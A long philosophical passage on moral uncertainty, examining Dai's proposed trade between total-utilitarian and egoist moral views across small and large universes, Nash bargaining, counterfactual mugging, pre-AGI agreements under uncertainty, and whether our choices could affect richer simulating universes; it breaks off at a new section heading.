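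Suppose an agent has equal credence in Tom's view and Eve's, and thinks a small and a large universe equally likely. It has one unit of resources in either universe. Tom's delegates value that unit at 1 in the small universe and at *K* in the large one, where *K* is greater than 1. Eve's delegates value it at 1 in both. Without a deal, each side controls half of the resources in either universe. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, starts similarly but without a parliament, giving each view a share of the agent's resources in proportion to its credence. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, likewise treats views as owners who can trade, and allows contracts about the future.

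Now Tom's delegates offer their half of the small universe in return for an extra share *x* of the large one. Each universe has a probability of ½, so their expected gain is ½(*Kx* − ½), while the gain to Eve's delegates is ½(½ − *x*). Both gains are positive if *x* is between 1/(2*K*) and ½. If *K* is 100, Tom's delegates would accept any extra share above 0.5% of the large universe, and Eve's would give up anything less than their full half.

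We can choose a single value of *x* within this range using the Nash bargaining solution, which is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Here it gives *x* = (*K* + 1)/(4*K*), or 0.2525 when *K* is 100.

| | Small universe | Large universe | Expected value to Tom's side | Expected value to Eve's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | Half each | Half each | 25.25 | 0.50 |
| Nash bargain | All to Eve's side | 75.25% to Tom's side | 37.63 | 0.62 |

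As *K* grows, *x* falls towards a limit of a quarter. Even if *K* were 3^^^3, Tom's side would get about three quarters of the large universe and nothing in the small one.

How much of the large universe Tom's side gets depends on the bargaining rule, but its loss of the small universe doesn't. If Tom's side kept some of the small universe and Eve's side kept some of the large one, they could swap a little of the first for slightly less of the second, and both would gain. So a deal that leaves no room for such a swap must give Tom's side either nothing in the small universe or everything in the large one. Eve's side would give up the whole large universe only in return for the whole small one, because otherwise it would be worse off than with no deal. At equal credence, Tom's side therefore gets nothing in the small universe under any deal that both sides would accept and couldn't both improve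 on.

More credence in Tom's view doesn't necessarily change this. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) adapts the Nash solution to unequal credences by raising each side's gain to the power of the agent's credence in that side before multiplying. If the agent has 90% credence in Tom's view and *K* is 100, Tom's side gives up its entire 90% of the small universe for the remaining 10% of the large one. An agent with 90% credence in total utilitarianism would therefore live as an egoist if it learned that its universe was small.

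Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also point out that there is no fact about what would happen if two moral views failed to agree, so we have to choose the disagreement point, which is what each side gets without a deal. One reasonable choice is half of each universe. Another is the worst result each side could get, which here is nothing in either universe. With that second choice, the Nash solution gives Tom's side all of the large universe and Eve's side all of the small one, so the concern about waste in this universe still disappears.

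Even a resource-satiable rival view, which hardly benefits from more resources, can end up with all of the small universe, as long as it benefits a little. Ben, who wanted a peaceful and varied society, got 90% of what he hoped for from one galaxy and 99% from ten. Suppose the pattern continues, so that *n* galaxies leave him 10%/*n* short, and that the small universe has a thousand galaxies and the large one a million. If Ben's delegates begin with half of each, they could take the whole of the small universe and keep only 1,100 galaxies in the large one. The sum of their shortfalls in the two universes would drop from 0.0200% to 0.0191%, and Ana's delegates, who want as many happy lives as possible, would nearly double their expected number of galaxies.

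But this assumes that galaxies are the only thing the delegates can trade. If the parliament also decides how much risk to take, Ana's delegates can offer caution, which Ben values more. Raising his society's chance of survival by one percentage point is worth about a hundred times as much to him as going from 500 galaxies to 1,000. Ana's side could offer caution in exchange for its share of the small universe and keep most of it. The trade Dai describes is therefore most convincing for things that both views always want more of, such as a person's money and working hours, and less convincing for galaxies.

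### What if the agent refuses to trade?

Many people will take this as a reason to reject the moral parliament. Dai also became more sceptical of it, but didn't think rejecting it would solve the problem. If an agent's moral views can't trade, it is likely to face cases where option A is at least as good as option B according to every view, and choose B anyway. In the example above, an agent that forbids trading splits both universes evenly, even though Tom's side and Eve's side would both prefer the deal. An agent that allows trading has to accept that it should ignore astronomical waste in a small universe, the conclusion that made trading look suspicious.

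Another response, which Dai also considers, is that there is no correct way to act under moral uncertainty. Dai compares asking for one to asking how to make decisions if you can't understand basic decision theory. If I should do whatever an ideal version of me would advise, that version has presumably settled its moral doubts and will tell me which morality is right. But as one reader replied to Dai, someone who doesn't understand decision theory can still follow useful rules of thumb from people who do understand it and are on their side. A morally uncertain person could presumably use the same kind of help, so this response isn't very convincing.

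Vladimir Nesov, another commenter on LessWrong, objected to the kind of deal the delegates were making. He argued that if they can make deals at all, they could agree on a single goal to follow from then on, which would formally end the moral uncertainty. A good goal would respond to whatever the agent later discovers, so Nesov thought the parliament shouldn't redistribute resources unconditionally when it could make the allocation depend on what turns out to be true. An agent that wastes its resources has none left to redirect, but it can't use up seats in the parliament this way.

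Someone replied that the two sides would still agree to a deal that takes power from Tom's delegates if the future turns out to be limited. Eve's delegates want Tom's to have less power whatever happens. Tom's delegates care most about futures with no fixed limit, so they will give up power in the near term in exchange for more power if the future has no such limit. Tom and Eve's original deal was already conditional too, since who compensates whom depends on the size of the universe.

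I think this answer succeeds against the objection as Nesov put it, but the objection is still a good reason to make the deal depend on more than cosmology. If the deal depended only on the size of the universe, an agent who later found a decisive argument for total utilitarianism would still have to live as an egoist in a small one. The delegates could add a clause that reopens the deal if the credences change a lot, and Tom's delegates would give up something to get it. They would still trade away the small universe in the cases where the credences don't change much.

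### Following one view, or adding them up

Dai's dilemma affects accounts that give each view its own share of control, which two well-known alternatives don't do. Newberry and Ord compare the alternatives using the case of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry, and would enjoy them in that order. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10% that the welfare of all animals does, and 20% in a view that forbids eating pork.

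If Kira follows her favourite theory, she acts on the view she has most credence in and orders the pie. Under a variant of this rule, she picks the option most likely to be permissible, which is the linguine, since it is permissible on views with a combined credence of 50%. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, she weights each view's scores by her credence in that view and adds them up. She then probably orders the curry, because eating animals could be a serious wrong while the differences in her own enjoyment are small. The parliament probably chooses the curry too, since no delegate strongly objects to it.

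In the two-universe case, an agent who follows their favourite theory never makes the trade. With 51% credence in Tom's view they act like Tom in both universes, and with 49% they act like Eve in both. This avoids Dai's dilemma, because the outcome is already the best one on one view, so no alternative is better on every view. But the account has well-known problems. Suppose someone has 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions of it. Egoism is then their favourite theory, and they have to follow it even where all ten versions agree that this is wrong. The account also ignores how much is at stake on the other views. An agent with 51% credence in Eve's view would ignore Tom's even in the large universe, where a slight effort might be worth 3^^^3 lives.

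Maximising expected choiceworthiness also avoids the dilemma if the agent uses one fixed scale for all its decisions, because an option that every view ranks above another then gets the higher total. Whether the agent acts as if it had made the trade depends on the scale. Let one unit of value on Tom's view count for *w* units on Eve's. At equal credence, Tom's view gets the small universe's resources if *w* > 1 and the large universe's if *wK* > 1. If *w* is between 1/*K* and 1, the result is an extreme form of the trade, in which Tom's view gets all of the large universe and Eve's gets all of the small one. If *w* > 1, Tom's view gets both.

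A scale based on everyday harms, like the stubbed toe in Ana and Ben's case, gives the second result. A universe that can perform 10¹²⁰ operations is small compared with one that can perform 3^^^3, but it is vast by everyday standards. At Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁷ operations per second for a human brain, it could in principle support more than 10⁹⁰ lives of a century each. An effort that made such a future even slightly more likely would be worth far more on Tom's view than anything the same effort could achieve for Eve would be worth on hers. The agent should then keep caring about waste in our universe, which is the opposite of what the parliament concludes. With 1% credence in Tom's view, *w* would have to be above 99 rather than above 1, but this hardly matters when the stakes differ by so many orders of magnitude.

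MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend the account only for cases where the agent can compare value across its moral views, and there is no agreed way to do this. One proposal is to make the gap between the best and worst outcomes equally large on every view. Suppose the agent does this for both universes together, with *K* equal to 100. Tom's view then gets about 0.01 for controlling the small universe and 0.99 for the large one, while Eve's gets 0.5 for each. The totals are highest if Eve's view controls the small universe and Tom's controls the large one, which is the same result as the trade, but without delegates or bargaining. If the agent instead sets the scale after learning that the universe is small, both views get 1 for controlling it, and the view with more credence gets control.

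So giving up on bargaining doesn't necessarily avoid the strange conclusion. In a 2019 forum thread, *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?* (richard_ngo), Dai called the problem a central open question for the moral parliament and for moral uncertainty in general. Dai said a version of it applies to expected choiceworthiness too, and was surprised that philosophers had done so little work on it.

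### Is bargaining the better account?

Bargaining is attractive mainly because it resists fanaticism, in which a view with very little credence decides everything because the stakes would be so high if it were true. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, explains that maximising expected choiceworthiness inherits this problem from expected value theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't feel anything. But there are about 10¹⁹ insects, so she devotes nearly all her time and money to a project that she believes is almost certainly worthless.

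In the two-universe case, suppose Tom's view has a credence of 1% and *K* can be as large as you like. Under the Nash solution, Tom's side gives up its 1% of the small universe, and its share of the large one rises from 1% to only about 1.01%. Under expected choiceworthiness, on any fixed scale that gives Tom's view some weight, his side gets the whole of the large universe once *K* is big enough. If *K* is infinite, expected choiceworthiness may be undefined, because a small chance of infinite value on one side and a small chance of infinite loss on the other have no definite sum. Someone who rejects expected choiceworthiness because it is fanatical therefore has some reason to accept bargaining, and with it the trade.

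It isn't clear that this is the right response. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are unsure whether fanaticism is a fault, and they show that the Nash solution can also be fanatical if the disagreement point is bad enough for the view with more credence. Newberry and Ord cite work by Nick Beckstead on ordinary uncertainty, which suggests that every account must be too reckless, be too timid or have circular preferences. Parliaments can have circular preferences. If three equal groups of delegates rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

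Bargaining can also support compromises that expected choiceworthiness rarely does. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who can't decide whether money does more good fighting poverty or helping animals. Many people in his position want to divide it between the two. If each view's value is proportional to the money spent, maximising expected choiceworthiness means giving everything to one cause, unless the two tie. The Nash solution allows him to divide the money, but rates tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to the winner as equally good. People who want to split the money don't usually think a coin toss would be just as good. By the same reasoning, the solution rates giving Tom's side three quarters of the large universe the same as giving it a three-quarters chance of the whole.

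Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against bargaining. In the forum thread, richard_ngo replied that people often have odd intuitions about expected value, and that if the wish to spread donations is misguided, the dislike of the coin might be too. In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, calls it an open question which of the two is better.

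The other objection in the 2019 paper is directly relevant to Dai's trade. Jenny has to choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters much more, and common-sense morality, on which not killing matters much more. If her views bargain over both choices at once, she lets the two people die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk. This scores 9 on both views, where the best possible score is 10. If they bargain over each choice separately, neither view has anything to offer the other, so she tosses a coin each time and her average score on both views is zero.

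The result of bargaining therefore depends on how many decisions the agent considers together. Newberry and Ord accept that a parliament that makes many narrow decisions can make a series of choices that is worse than some other series according to every moral view. A single decision about the agent's whole life would avoid this, but nobody could work it out in practice. They suggest using common sense about when to convene the parliament.

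The outcome of Dai's trade depends on this choice. If the parliament considers both universes before anyone knows which is real, Tom's delegates trade away their half of the small one. If it first meets after the agent has learned that the universe is small, they have no large universe to trade for, so they keep their half.

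## Does a bargain count if it was never made, and should one be made now?

Some people think that an agent who knows its universe is small should still honour the bargain its moral views would have struck before it found out. Their reasoning comes from a puzzle about a coin.

### Paying after losing the toss

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) imagines a perfectly honest being called Omega, which can predict what people would do even in situations that never arise. Omega tosses a fair coin, which comes up tails, and asks you for $100. It explains that on heads it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. Nothing else depends on your choice, and you will never meet Omega again.

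Paying now seems absurd, because the coin has already landed. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying was worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. If you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to somebody else for refusing Omega, and even a causal decision theorist would have told you to sign. But you hear about the game only after the toss. Nesov also makes the coin deterministic, so you can't tell yourself that a version of you in another branch of the universe is collecting the $10,000.

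Causal and evidential decision theorists both keep the $100, as LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* notes. Paying neither causes a gain nor provides evidence of one, because you already know the coin landed tails. An updateless agent pays. According to *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), even after seeing tails it gives the heads and tails worlds equal weight, as it would have done before the toss.

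One argument for paying is that if the coin had landed heads and Omega had given you nothing because you would have refused on tails, you would wish you were the sort of person who pays. To be that sort of person, you have to pay when the coin lands tails. The argument is stronger in a symmetric version of the game, where Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands and then gives $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid on the other side. People who always pay end up $9,900 richer however the coin lands, while people who always refuse get nothing.

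Philosophers' standard answer to arguments like this is that it can be useful to be somebody who would pay Omega, and still be a mistake to pay. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* illustrates the reasoning with a case of blackmail. Stormy is thinking of blackmailing Donald over an indiscretion. If she does, he will be better off paying her than letting the secret come out. If she knew that he would irrationally expose them both instead, she wouldn't try it. Donald would therefore be better off if he were known to be irrational, but it doesn't follow that exposing them both would be rational.

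An everyday case suggests we should be careful with our intuitions here. Suppose a lottery company offers you one of its last two tickets for $100, with a prize of $10,000, while you are out. Your neighbour Bob buys it for you, and it loses. Most people would probably pay Bob back. But Bob is a friend and you want him to do this sort of thing again, and neither is true of Omega.

Paying looks worse when the stakes are higher. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined that on heads Omega would have filled ten regions the size of the observable universe with everything we could wish for, and that on tails it asks you to blow up this one. Someone who thinks they face such a choice has probably gone mad, as another commenter observed of a similar example. But if we set that worry aside, an updateless agent would agree to blow up our region, which is uncomfortably close to giving up one's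 own universe for a bigger one that doesn't exist.

### From the coin to the moral parliament

In Dai's trade, the size of the universe takes the place of the coin. Suppose again that Tom's side values the small universe at 1 and the large one at 100, and that both are equally likely. Under the Nash bargain, Tom's side gives up its half of the small universe for about another quarter of the large one. Before anyone knows which universe is real, this is worth ½ × 25.25 − ½ × 0.5, or about 12.4, to Tom's side. Once the agent learns that the universe is small, Tom's side loses 0.5 and gains nothing by honouring the bargain. An agent that would pay Omega seems to have the same reason to hand the small universe to Eve's side. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* describes this as behaving as if the deal had been made, and adds that a total utilitarian may not accept it for various reasons.

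No Omega connects the two universes, but the parliament may not need one, because both sides belong to the same agent. If that agent has a general rule of honouring bargains that its views would have made, it follows the rule in whichever universe it finds itself. Tom's side therefore gives way in this universe, just as Eve's side would have done in the other.

But most people have never had such a rule. If cosmologists had found that the universe could support unlimited computation, an ordinary person's selfish side would have gone on spending money as before. Tom's side would have received nothing, so it seems to have little reason to pay now. Someone who adopts the rule today can't claim that they would have followed it years ago.

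A reader who replied to Dai raised a more practical version of this worry. People who give up most of their comforts for the far future often become less productive, sometimes for years. If the selfish side can't make the sacrifice it owes in a large universe, the deal fails, and the other side shouldn't have to give anything up in a small one. However, the sacrifice could be small enough for most people to manage, since Tom's side would accept an extra 1% of the large universe.

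Eve's egoism may also be hard to fit into updateless decision theory. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai points out that the theory assumes an agent without indexical values, which refer to oneself or to the present, such as wanting to be happy. Humans seem to have such values. An updateless agent ranks whole histories of the world, so it isn't clear how it could represent Eve's wish that she in particular should do well. The trade works better with a partner like Ben, who wants a certain kind of society to exist, but Ben's delegates may prefer to bargain for caution rather than galaxies.

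### Which earlier ignorance counts?

In Nesov's game, the relevant moment is clearly just before the toss, but real life has no such moment. Dai looks back to a time when unlimited computation still seemed possible, but people who learned cosmology later never had that uncertainty. It would be odd if they had to care more about astronomical waste than an older colleague with the same evidence and values.

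Updateless decision theory avoids this by going back to a prior, a set of probabilities from before any evidence came in. But nobody has ever held such a prior, and the outcome depends on the probabilities it assigns. Eve's side values resources equally in every universe, so it will trade its share of one universe for a share of another based only on how likely each universe is. Tom's side can therefore give up its share of the smaller universes to get more of the larger ones. If they trade at close to fair odds, Tom's side ends up with all of the largest universes, which have a combined probability of about one half, and Eve's side gets the rest.

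If the only possible universes allow 10¹²⁰ or 3^^^3 operations, ours is the small one and goes to Eve's side. But a prior from before we knew anything would also include universes in which people can never leave their planet. If those universes have most of the weight, ours is among the largest and goes to Tom's side. Other bargaining rules divide the universes differently but also depend on the prior. So two agents with the same moral views, evidence and bargaining rule could reach opposite conclusions about waste in our universe because they use different priors.

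The prior matters even in the coin game. The comments on *Counterfactual Mugging* introduce No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Let *p* be the probability of meeting No-mega rather than Omega. A policy of paying is then worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. One reply is that No-mega is no more likely than a being who rewards people for paying, so the two cancel out. Another is that once Omega has appeared, we know we are not dealing with No-mega. But an agent that updates on Omega's appearance needs a reason not to update on the coin landing tails, and if it updates on both, it will refuse to pay.

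It is also unclear whether the agent should disregard what it has worked out as well as what it has observed. If the universe's capacity for computation follows from laws of physics that the agent already knows, the agent was uncertain about that capacity only because it hadn't done the calculation. Dai reports that nobody knows how to make the most obvious version of logical updatelessness work.

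### One act at a time, or a whole life at once

Toby Ord, replying to Dai, raised a general problem about when the parliament should make its decisions. If it holds a new election before each action, it misses swaps between earlier and later decisions, as Jenny's views did when they bargained over each choice separately. If it instead settles all the agent's future choices at once, it isn't clear how it should respond when the agent learns more about ethics. Ord tentatively preferred the single decision, with a separate plan for each way the agent's credences might change, weighted by its probability.

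A parliament that decides one act at a time has no earlier bargain to honour. The unmade bargain therefore counts only if the parliament makes one decision for a whole life, and that decision has to allow for changes in credence. Suppose an agent had 10% credence in Tom's view when the size of the universe was uncertain, and has 60% now. If only the original credences count, the agent has to ignore everything it has since learned about ethics. Using today's credences would mean updating on moral arguments but not on cosmology, which seems arbitrary. Ord's separate plans would avoid this choice, but someone would have to judge how likely each change in credence was from a starting point that the agent never occupied. Newberry and Ord also leave open when a parliament may repeal its policies.

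A parliament that bargains over future changes of credence may also try to prevent them. Plant lists as an open question whether internal bargaining can account for the value of moral information. Suppose Ben's delegates have 500 of 1,000 galaxies, which gives Ben about 99.98% of what he hopes for. The agent could study a question whose answer is equally likely to give his side all the seats or none. This would reduce his expected satisfaction to about 50%, so his delegates would make large concessions to stop the agent from finding out whether they are right. This seems a bad way to respond to moral uncertainty.

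The reader who raised the point about lost productivity also told Dai that ordinary learning already does what the bargain is supposed to do. A philanthropist who isn't sure how large the universe is might plan to divide her money equally between near-term and long-term causes. If she then learns that the universe can perform 3^^^3 operations, she gives more to long-term causes, because each dollar does more good there, and if she learns that it can perform only 10¹²⁰, she gives more to near-term ones. She can make either change without consulting an imaginary agreement with her past self.

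Her giving moves in the same direction as under the bargain, but not necessarily by the same amount. A universe that can perform 10¹²⁰ operations could still hold so many lives that she gives nearly everything to long-term causes, whereas the bargain would leave them with nothing. If each moral view gets a fixed share of her resources, learning the size of the universe doesn't change those shares. So ordinary updating is an alternative to the bargain, and it seems the natural one for anyone who would refuse Omega.

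When a reader asked for the argument against acting on the unmade bargain, Dai had no specific one, but replied that the conclusion was counterintuitive, that updateless decision theory might be wrong, and that nobody knew what its mathematics implied for humans. The theory assumes that an agent can read its own source code and so work out how its decisions correlate with those of others, which humans can't do. In a later post, Dai was still unsure whether the theory was on the right track, and said that most of the problems it raises are wide open.

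These doubts don't quite settle the matter, because someone who hedges between decision theories according to the stakes, as the Evidentialist's Wager recommends, might honour the bargain even with little confidence in updatelessness. In the example, Tom's side stands to gain 12.4 if the updateless view is right and to lose 0.5 if it is wrong, so a credence of about 4% would be enough. In a large enough universe, almost any credence would be enough. But the conclusion then depends on a very unlikely theory with very high stakes, which is the kind of fanaticism that the parliament was meant to avoid. For most agents, the case for honouring a bargain they never made is weak.

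### Deals that need ignorance

Real agreements about questions that are still open don't face this problem, because they don't require updateless reasoning. Dai also asked whether the delegates should start making such deals now, since cosmology and the physics of computation are still somewhat uncertain. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) discusses whether states and individuals should make similar deals before an intelligence explosion, a period in which artificial intelligence drives extremely fast progress. Some agreements about the future can only be made early, just as you can't insure a house against a lightning strike that has already happened.

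In the paper's first example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take control of nearly everything. The winner would have 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each power's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, the gamble has an expected utility of ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, the same as 100 units for certain. An agreement to divide everything equally would give each of them 5,000.

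At even odds, each power would accept any split that gave it at least 100 units, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 to bargain over. If the United States has a probability *p* of winning, the surplus is 10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1−*p*)). It falls to 6,016 at *p* = 0.9 and to 879 at *p* = 0.99. Neither side can expect *p* to move in a particular direction, because it would already have adjusted its estimate. But the surplus curve bends downwards, so a move away from even odds reduces the surplus by more than an equal move towards them increases it. So the surplus shrinks on average over time, and there is always some early deal that both sides would prefer to waiting.

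This result depends on the values being logarithmic. To a power with linear values, an even chance of 10,000 units or 1 is worth 5,000.5 units, slightly more than the deal offers. Agreements about relative shares therefore appeal to parties who fear losing everything, but not to someone like Ana, who wants as many happy lives as possible and doesn't mind risk.

She has more to gain from the other two kinds of deal. In deals about material stakes, the parties don't know how much there will be to divide. Suppose a risk-neutral person and a risk-averse person will each have 100 units in a rich future or 10 in a poor one, and the two futures are equally likely. If the risk-averse person agrees to give the other 30 units in the rich future and receive 8 in the poor one, the risk-neutral person's expected holdings rise from 55 to 66. If the risk-averse person has logarithmic utility, their prospects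 improve from the equivalent of a guaranteed 31.6 units to about 35.5.

In deals about normative stakes, the parties are uncertain about a moral or philosophical question. Suppose Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that the total view is right, meaning that the value of an outcome is the total wellbeing in it, and that resources would then do 100 times as much good. Her partner values resources equally either way, and each of them will have 50 units whichever view is right. They agree that Ava will get all of her partner's units if the total view is right and give up 6 of her own if it is wrong. Her expected moral impact rises from 545 to 1,039.6, and her partner's expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4. They would need a judge to decide who had won, and Forethought suggests that they might agree in advance on an AI model, the exact question to ask it, and the date.

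Ava can't do much better than double her impact, because her partner has no more units to sell. In a large market with few people like her, she could multiply it by about nine. The limit would be ten, the inverse of the 10% probability, even if resources did 10¹⁰⁰ times as much good in the case she cares about. Similarly, if Tom's delegates start with half of the large universe, the trade can at most double what they have there, however large that universe is.

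### How much would safeguards protect?

The ignorance that makes these deals possible may also lead people to make them badly. Forethought distinguishes regret at losing a fair gamble, which everybody accepts as a possibility, from discovering that the gamble was a mistake. Somebody might sell a claim on distant stars because they can't imagine how they would use so much wealth, and later think of many uses. If people can no longer earn much by working, they may never recover from this. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders ended up with most of the wealth.

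One proposed safeguard is a test people would have to pass before making a deal. It might prevent the most obviously confused decisions, but it is hard to see who could set it. People already disagree about how much understanding somebody needs to consent to euthanasia or to donate an organ. A test about the value of galaxies would also have to measure wisdom people are expected to gain only later.

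Another proposal is a clause that cancels a deal if an agreed judge, possibly a future AI model, decides that it was badly conceived given what the parties knew at the time. Courts already release people from contracts signed under duress or by mistake, though poor judgement alone isn't usually enough. The danger is that the loser will always claim to have made a mistake. But a deal can be worth making even if it might collapse. If the agreement between the two powers had a 20% chance of collapsing and returning both to the original gamble, it would still be worth about 2,290 units to each, compared with 100 for no deal.

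A limit on how much anyone can stake seems the most reliable safeguard, because it doesn't require a judgement about who is wise. Forethought's example is 10% of a person's eventual claim on future resources. How much this sacrifices depends on the kind of deal. If Ava and her partner could trade only a tenth as much, she would get a tenth of the gain. But if the victorious power gave the loser just 10% of its 10,000 units, the arrangement would be worth about 3,000 units to each power in advance, because avoiding ruin matters much more to a party with logarithmic utility than getting an equal share. A limit therefore preserves most of the benefit of insurance but gives up most of the benefit of concentrating resources where one thinks they matter most.

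Owen Cotton-Barratt made a different suggestion in reply to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* by Forethought and finm (2026), a summary of the paper. If the parties can trust wiser people in the future to cancel a bad deal, perhaps they could agree only on general principles of exchange now and leave those people to work out the terms. This would reduce the risk of early mistakes. However, by then somebody will have won, and the winner will have a strong reason to influence how people interpret the principles. The parties would therefore still have to decide who will interpret them before they know who will win.

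Another reply proposed that the two powers jointly build a single superintelligence with a moral parliament that gives each some influence. The commenter thought trading between moral views would be easier within one agent than between two powers that might fight over space or waste its resources racing to claim them.

### Could any of this work without contact?

A moral parliament that starts making deals now can use some of the same protections. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the universe can perform only 10¹²⁰ operations, and Tom's side and Eve's side have equal seats. If Tom's side values a larger universe 100 times as much, then under the Nash bargain it gives up about half of its share of the small universe in return for all of the large one. If it values the larger universe a million times as much, it gives up its entire share of the small universe, even though the universe is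 almost certainly small. If each side could stake at most 10% of its share, Tom's side would keep 45% of the small universe.

The agent has to enforce such a deal against itself. It could give its money to a trust or sign a contract with somebody else, as a person who knew about Omega's game in advance could have done. States need stronger arrangements, because a power that has won can ignore sanctions and a bad reputation. Forethought suggests that states might grow at the same pace, so that neither gets far enough ahead to break the agreement safely, or build an AI system together to enforce it. Both arrangements require each side to inspect what the other is doing, which is impossible for agents who can never communicate.

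A limit on stakes is the easiest safeguard to apply to acausal deals, because a civilisation can adopt one alone. It might devote at most a tenth of its resources to the values of distant strangers. Under ECL, this would be evidence that similar civilisations are setting similar limits, so it should expect less help in return. But if acausal bargaining turns out to be a mistake, the civilisation will have lost at most a tenth of what it had.

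Clauses for cancelling a deal are much harder to use. If a civilisation would abandon any bargain as soon as it found itself on the losing side, a good predictor would foresee this and offer it nothing, just as Omega offers nothing to people who refuse to pay. A narrower clause that cancelled only bargains that were badly conceived from the start wouldn't necessarily deter a trading partner. But the two sides would have no common judge, so each would have to predict what the other counts as badly conceived. Near-copies might manage this, and perhaps superintelligences with very good models of each other, but humans couldn't.

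A civilisation could also test its own understanding, by refusing to make acausal deals until it has studied them for a long time. It would lose only a tiny fraction of its resources by waiting a few thousand years. But evidential agents lose their reason to cooperate once they know what distant agents have done, so they would have to study ethics and decision theory while avoiding evidence about their partners' choices.

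An updateless civilisation could wait until it was wise and then keep whatever bargain would have looked best before it knew who would gain, so the rule that deals must happen early or never wouldn't apply to it. But it would have to separate what it had learned about how to judge a bargain from what it had learned about who won, and one discovery can teach it both. For example, if it found out that digital minds can't be conscious, it would better understand what a galaxy full of computers is worth, but it would also know that everyone who had wanted to fill galaxies with digital people had lost.

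## Is more at stake in larger universes than in ours?

Even if a total utilitarian sees no reason to honour a bargain she never made, and so keeps her claim on this universe, filling it with good lives may not be the best use of it. If the far richer universes that Dai considers in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* exist and our choices can affect them, improving one of them slightly could be worth more than everything our own could ever contain. A civilisation that accepted this would still want resources, but it would use some of them to find out how to affect other universes.

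### Leaving a simulation, and managing without one

Dai starts from Tegmark's suggestion that every mathematical structure exists. A universe that allows 3^^^3 operations, or an unlimited number, may be just as mathematically consistent as ours, which allows 10¹²⁰. If all of these universes exist, some of the larger ones probably contain computers that simulate ours and everyone in it.

The simulated versions of us might get out in four ways. They could exploit a flaw in the computer's hardware or software, or a flaw in the psychology of whoever runs it. The simulators might also let them out for moral reasons, or for purposes of their own, such as wanting somebody to talk to or play with. The last three ways require somebody to be running the simulation, but a vast universe could also contain what Dai calls a natural simulation, a process that happens to carry out the same computation as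 our universe without anybody intending it.

Dai also describes two ways of influencing a universe that isn't simulating us. The first involves a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can tell whether any given computer program will eventually stop. No ordinary computer can do this for every program, but some mathematical structures contain such devices. Suppose a being with an oracle asks about a program that traces the history of a universe like ours and stops if its inhabitants ever abolish war. The answer depends on what we decide, even though the oracle doesn't run the program step by step. The being may then act on that answer. In the second, a superintelligence without an oracle could predict our decisions by reasoning about them, as the predictor does in Newcomb's problem, and act on its prediction.

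One commenter objected that Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Hypothesis doesn't imply that halting oracles exist. Dai replied that Tegmark now uses this name for the claim that our own physical reality is a mathematical structure, which leaves open whether other structures exist. Dai's argument depends on the stronger claim that all mathematical structures exist.

### What has to be true

The argument gives us a reason to act only if four claims are all true: the richer universes exist, what happens in them depends on our choices, somebody can work out how it depends on them, and a universe's importance is roughly proportional to its size.

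The evidence that richer universes exist is weaker than the evidence for the large world that ECL requires. If space is infinite, it contains a great many places like ours, but places with the same physics have the same limits. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, cite the objection that nobody could ever reach Tegmark's other universes or show that they don't exist.

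Even if larger universes exist, a simulation of us in one gives us influence there only if something outside the simulation responds to what happens inside it, and the simulators may never look. Escaping from a simulation would be an ordinary causal process, so a causal decision theorist who thought she might be in one could try to escape, but she would give no weight to influence through an oracle or a distant predictor.

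The outer universe may also be no richer than ours. Bostrom's simulation argument is about advanced civilisations that simulate their own ancestors, presumably in a universe much like the simulated one. A commenter pointed out that we might then have to get through many layers of universes like ours to reach a rich one. Dai answered that if every structure exists, rich universes also simulate us directly, and the extra copies in the lower layers don't reduce what we can achieve through the direct ones. But the attempt uses more resources in total, because every copy spends some on it. Dai suggested that our descendants could wait for a historically dull period before trying, since universes like ours presumably simulate mainly the interesting ones.

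Dai imagines a superintelligence descended from us using part of our universe's resources to search for richer universes that depend on us, and then choosing the actions with the best expected consequences in them. But simulators in different universes may reward opposite actions, as Omega and No-mega do. If every structure exists, then for any simulator who frees civilisations that behave in one way, there is presumably another who frees those that do the opposite. The superintelligence can prefer one policy to the other only if some universes count for more, so it needs a way of weighting them.

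### Does a larger universe count for more?

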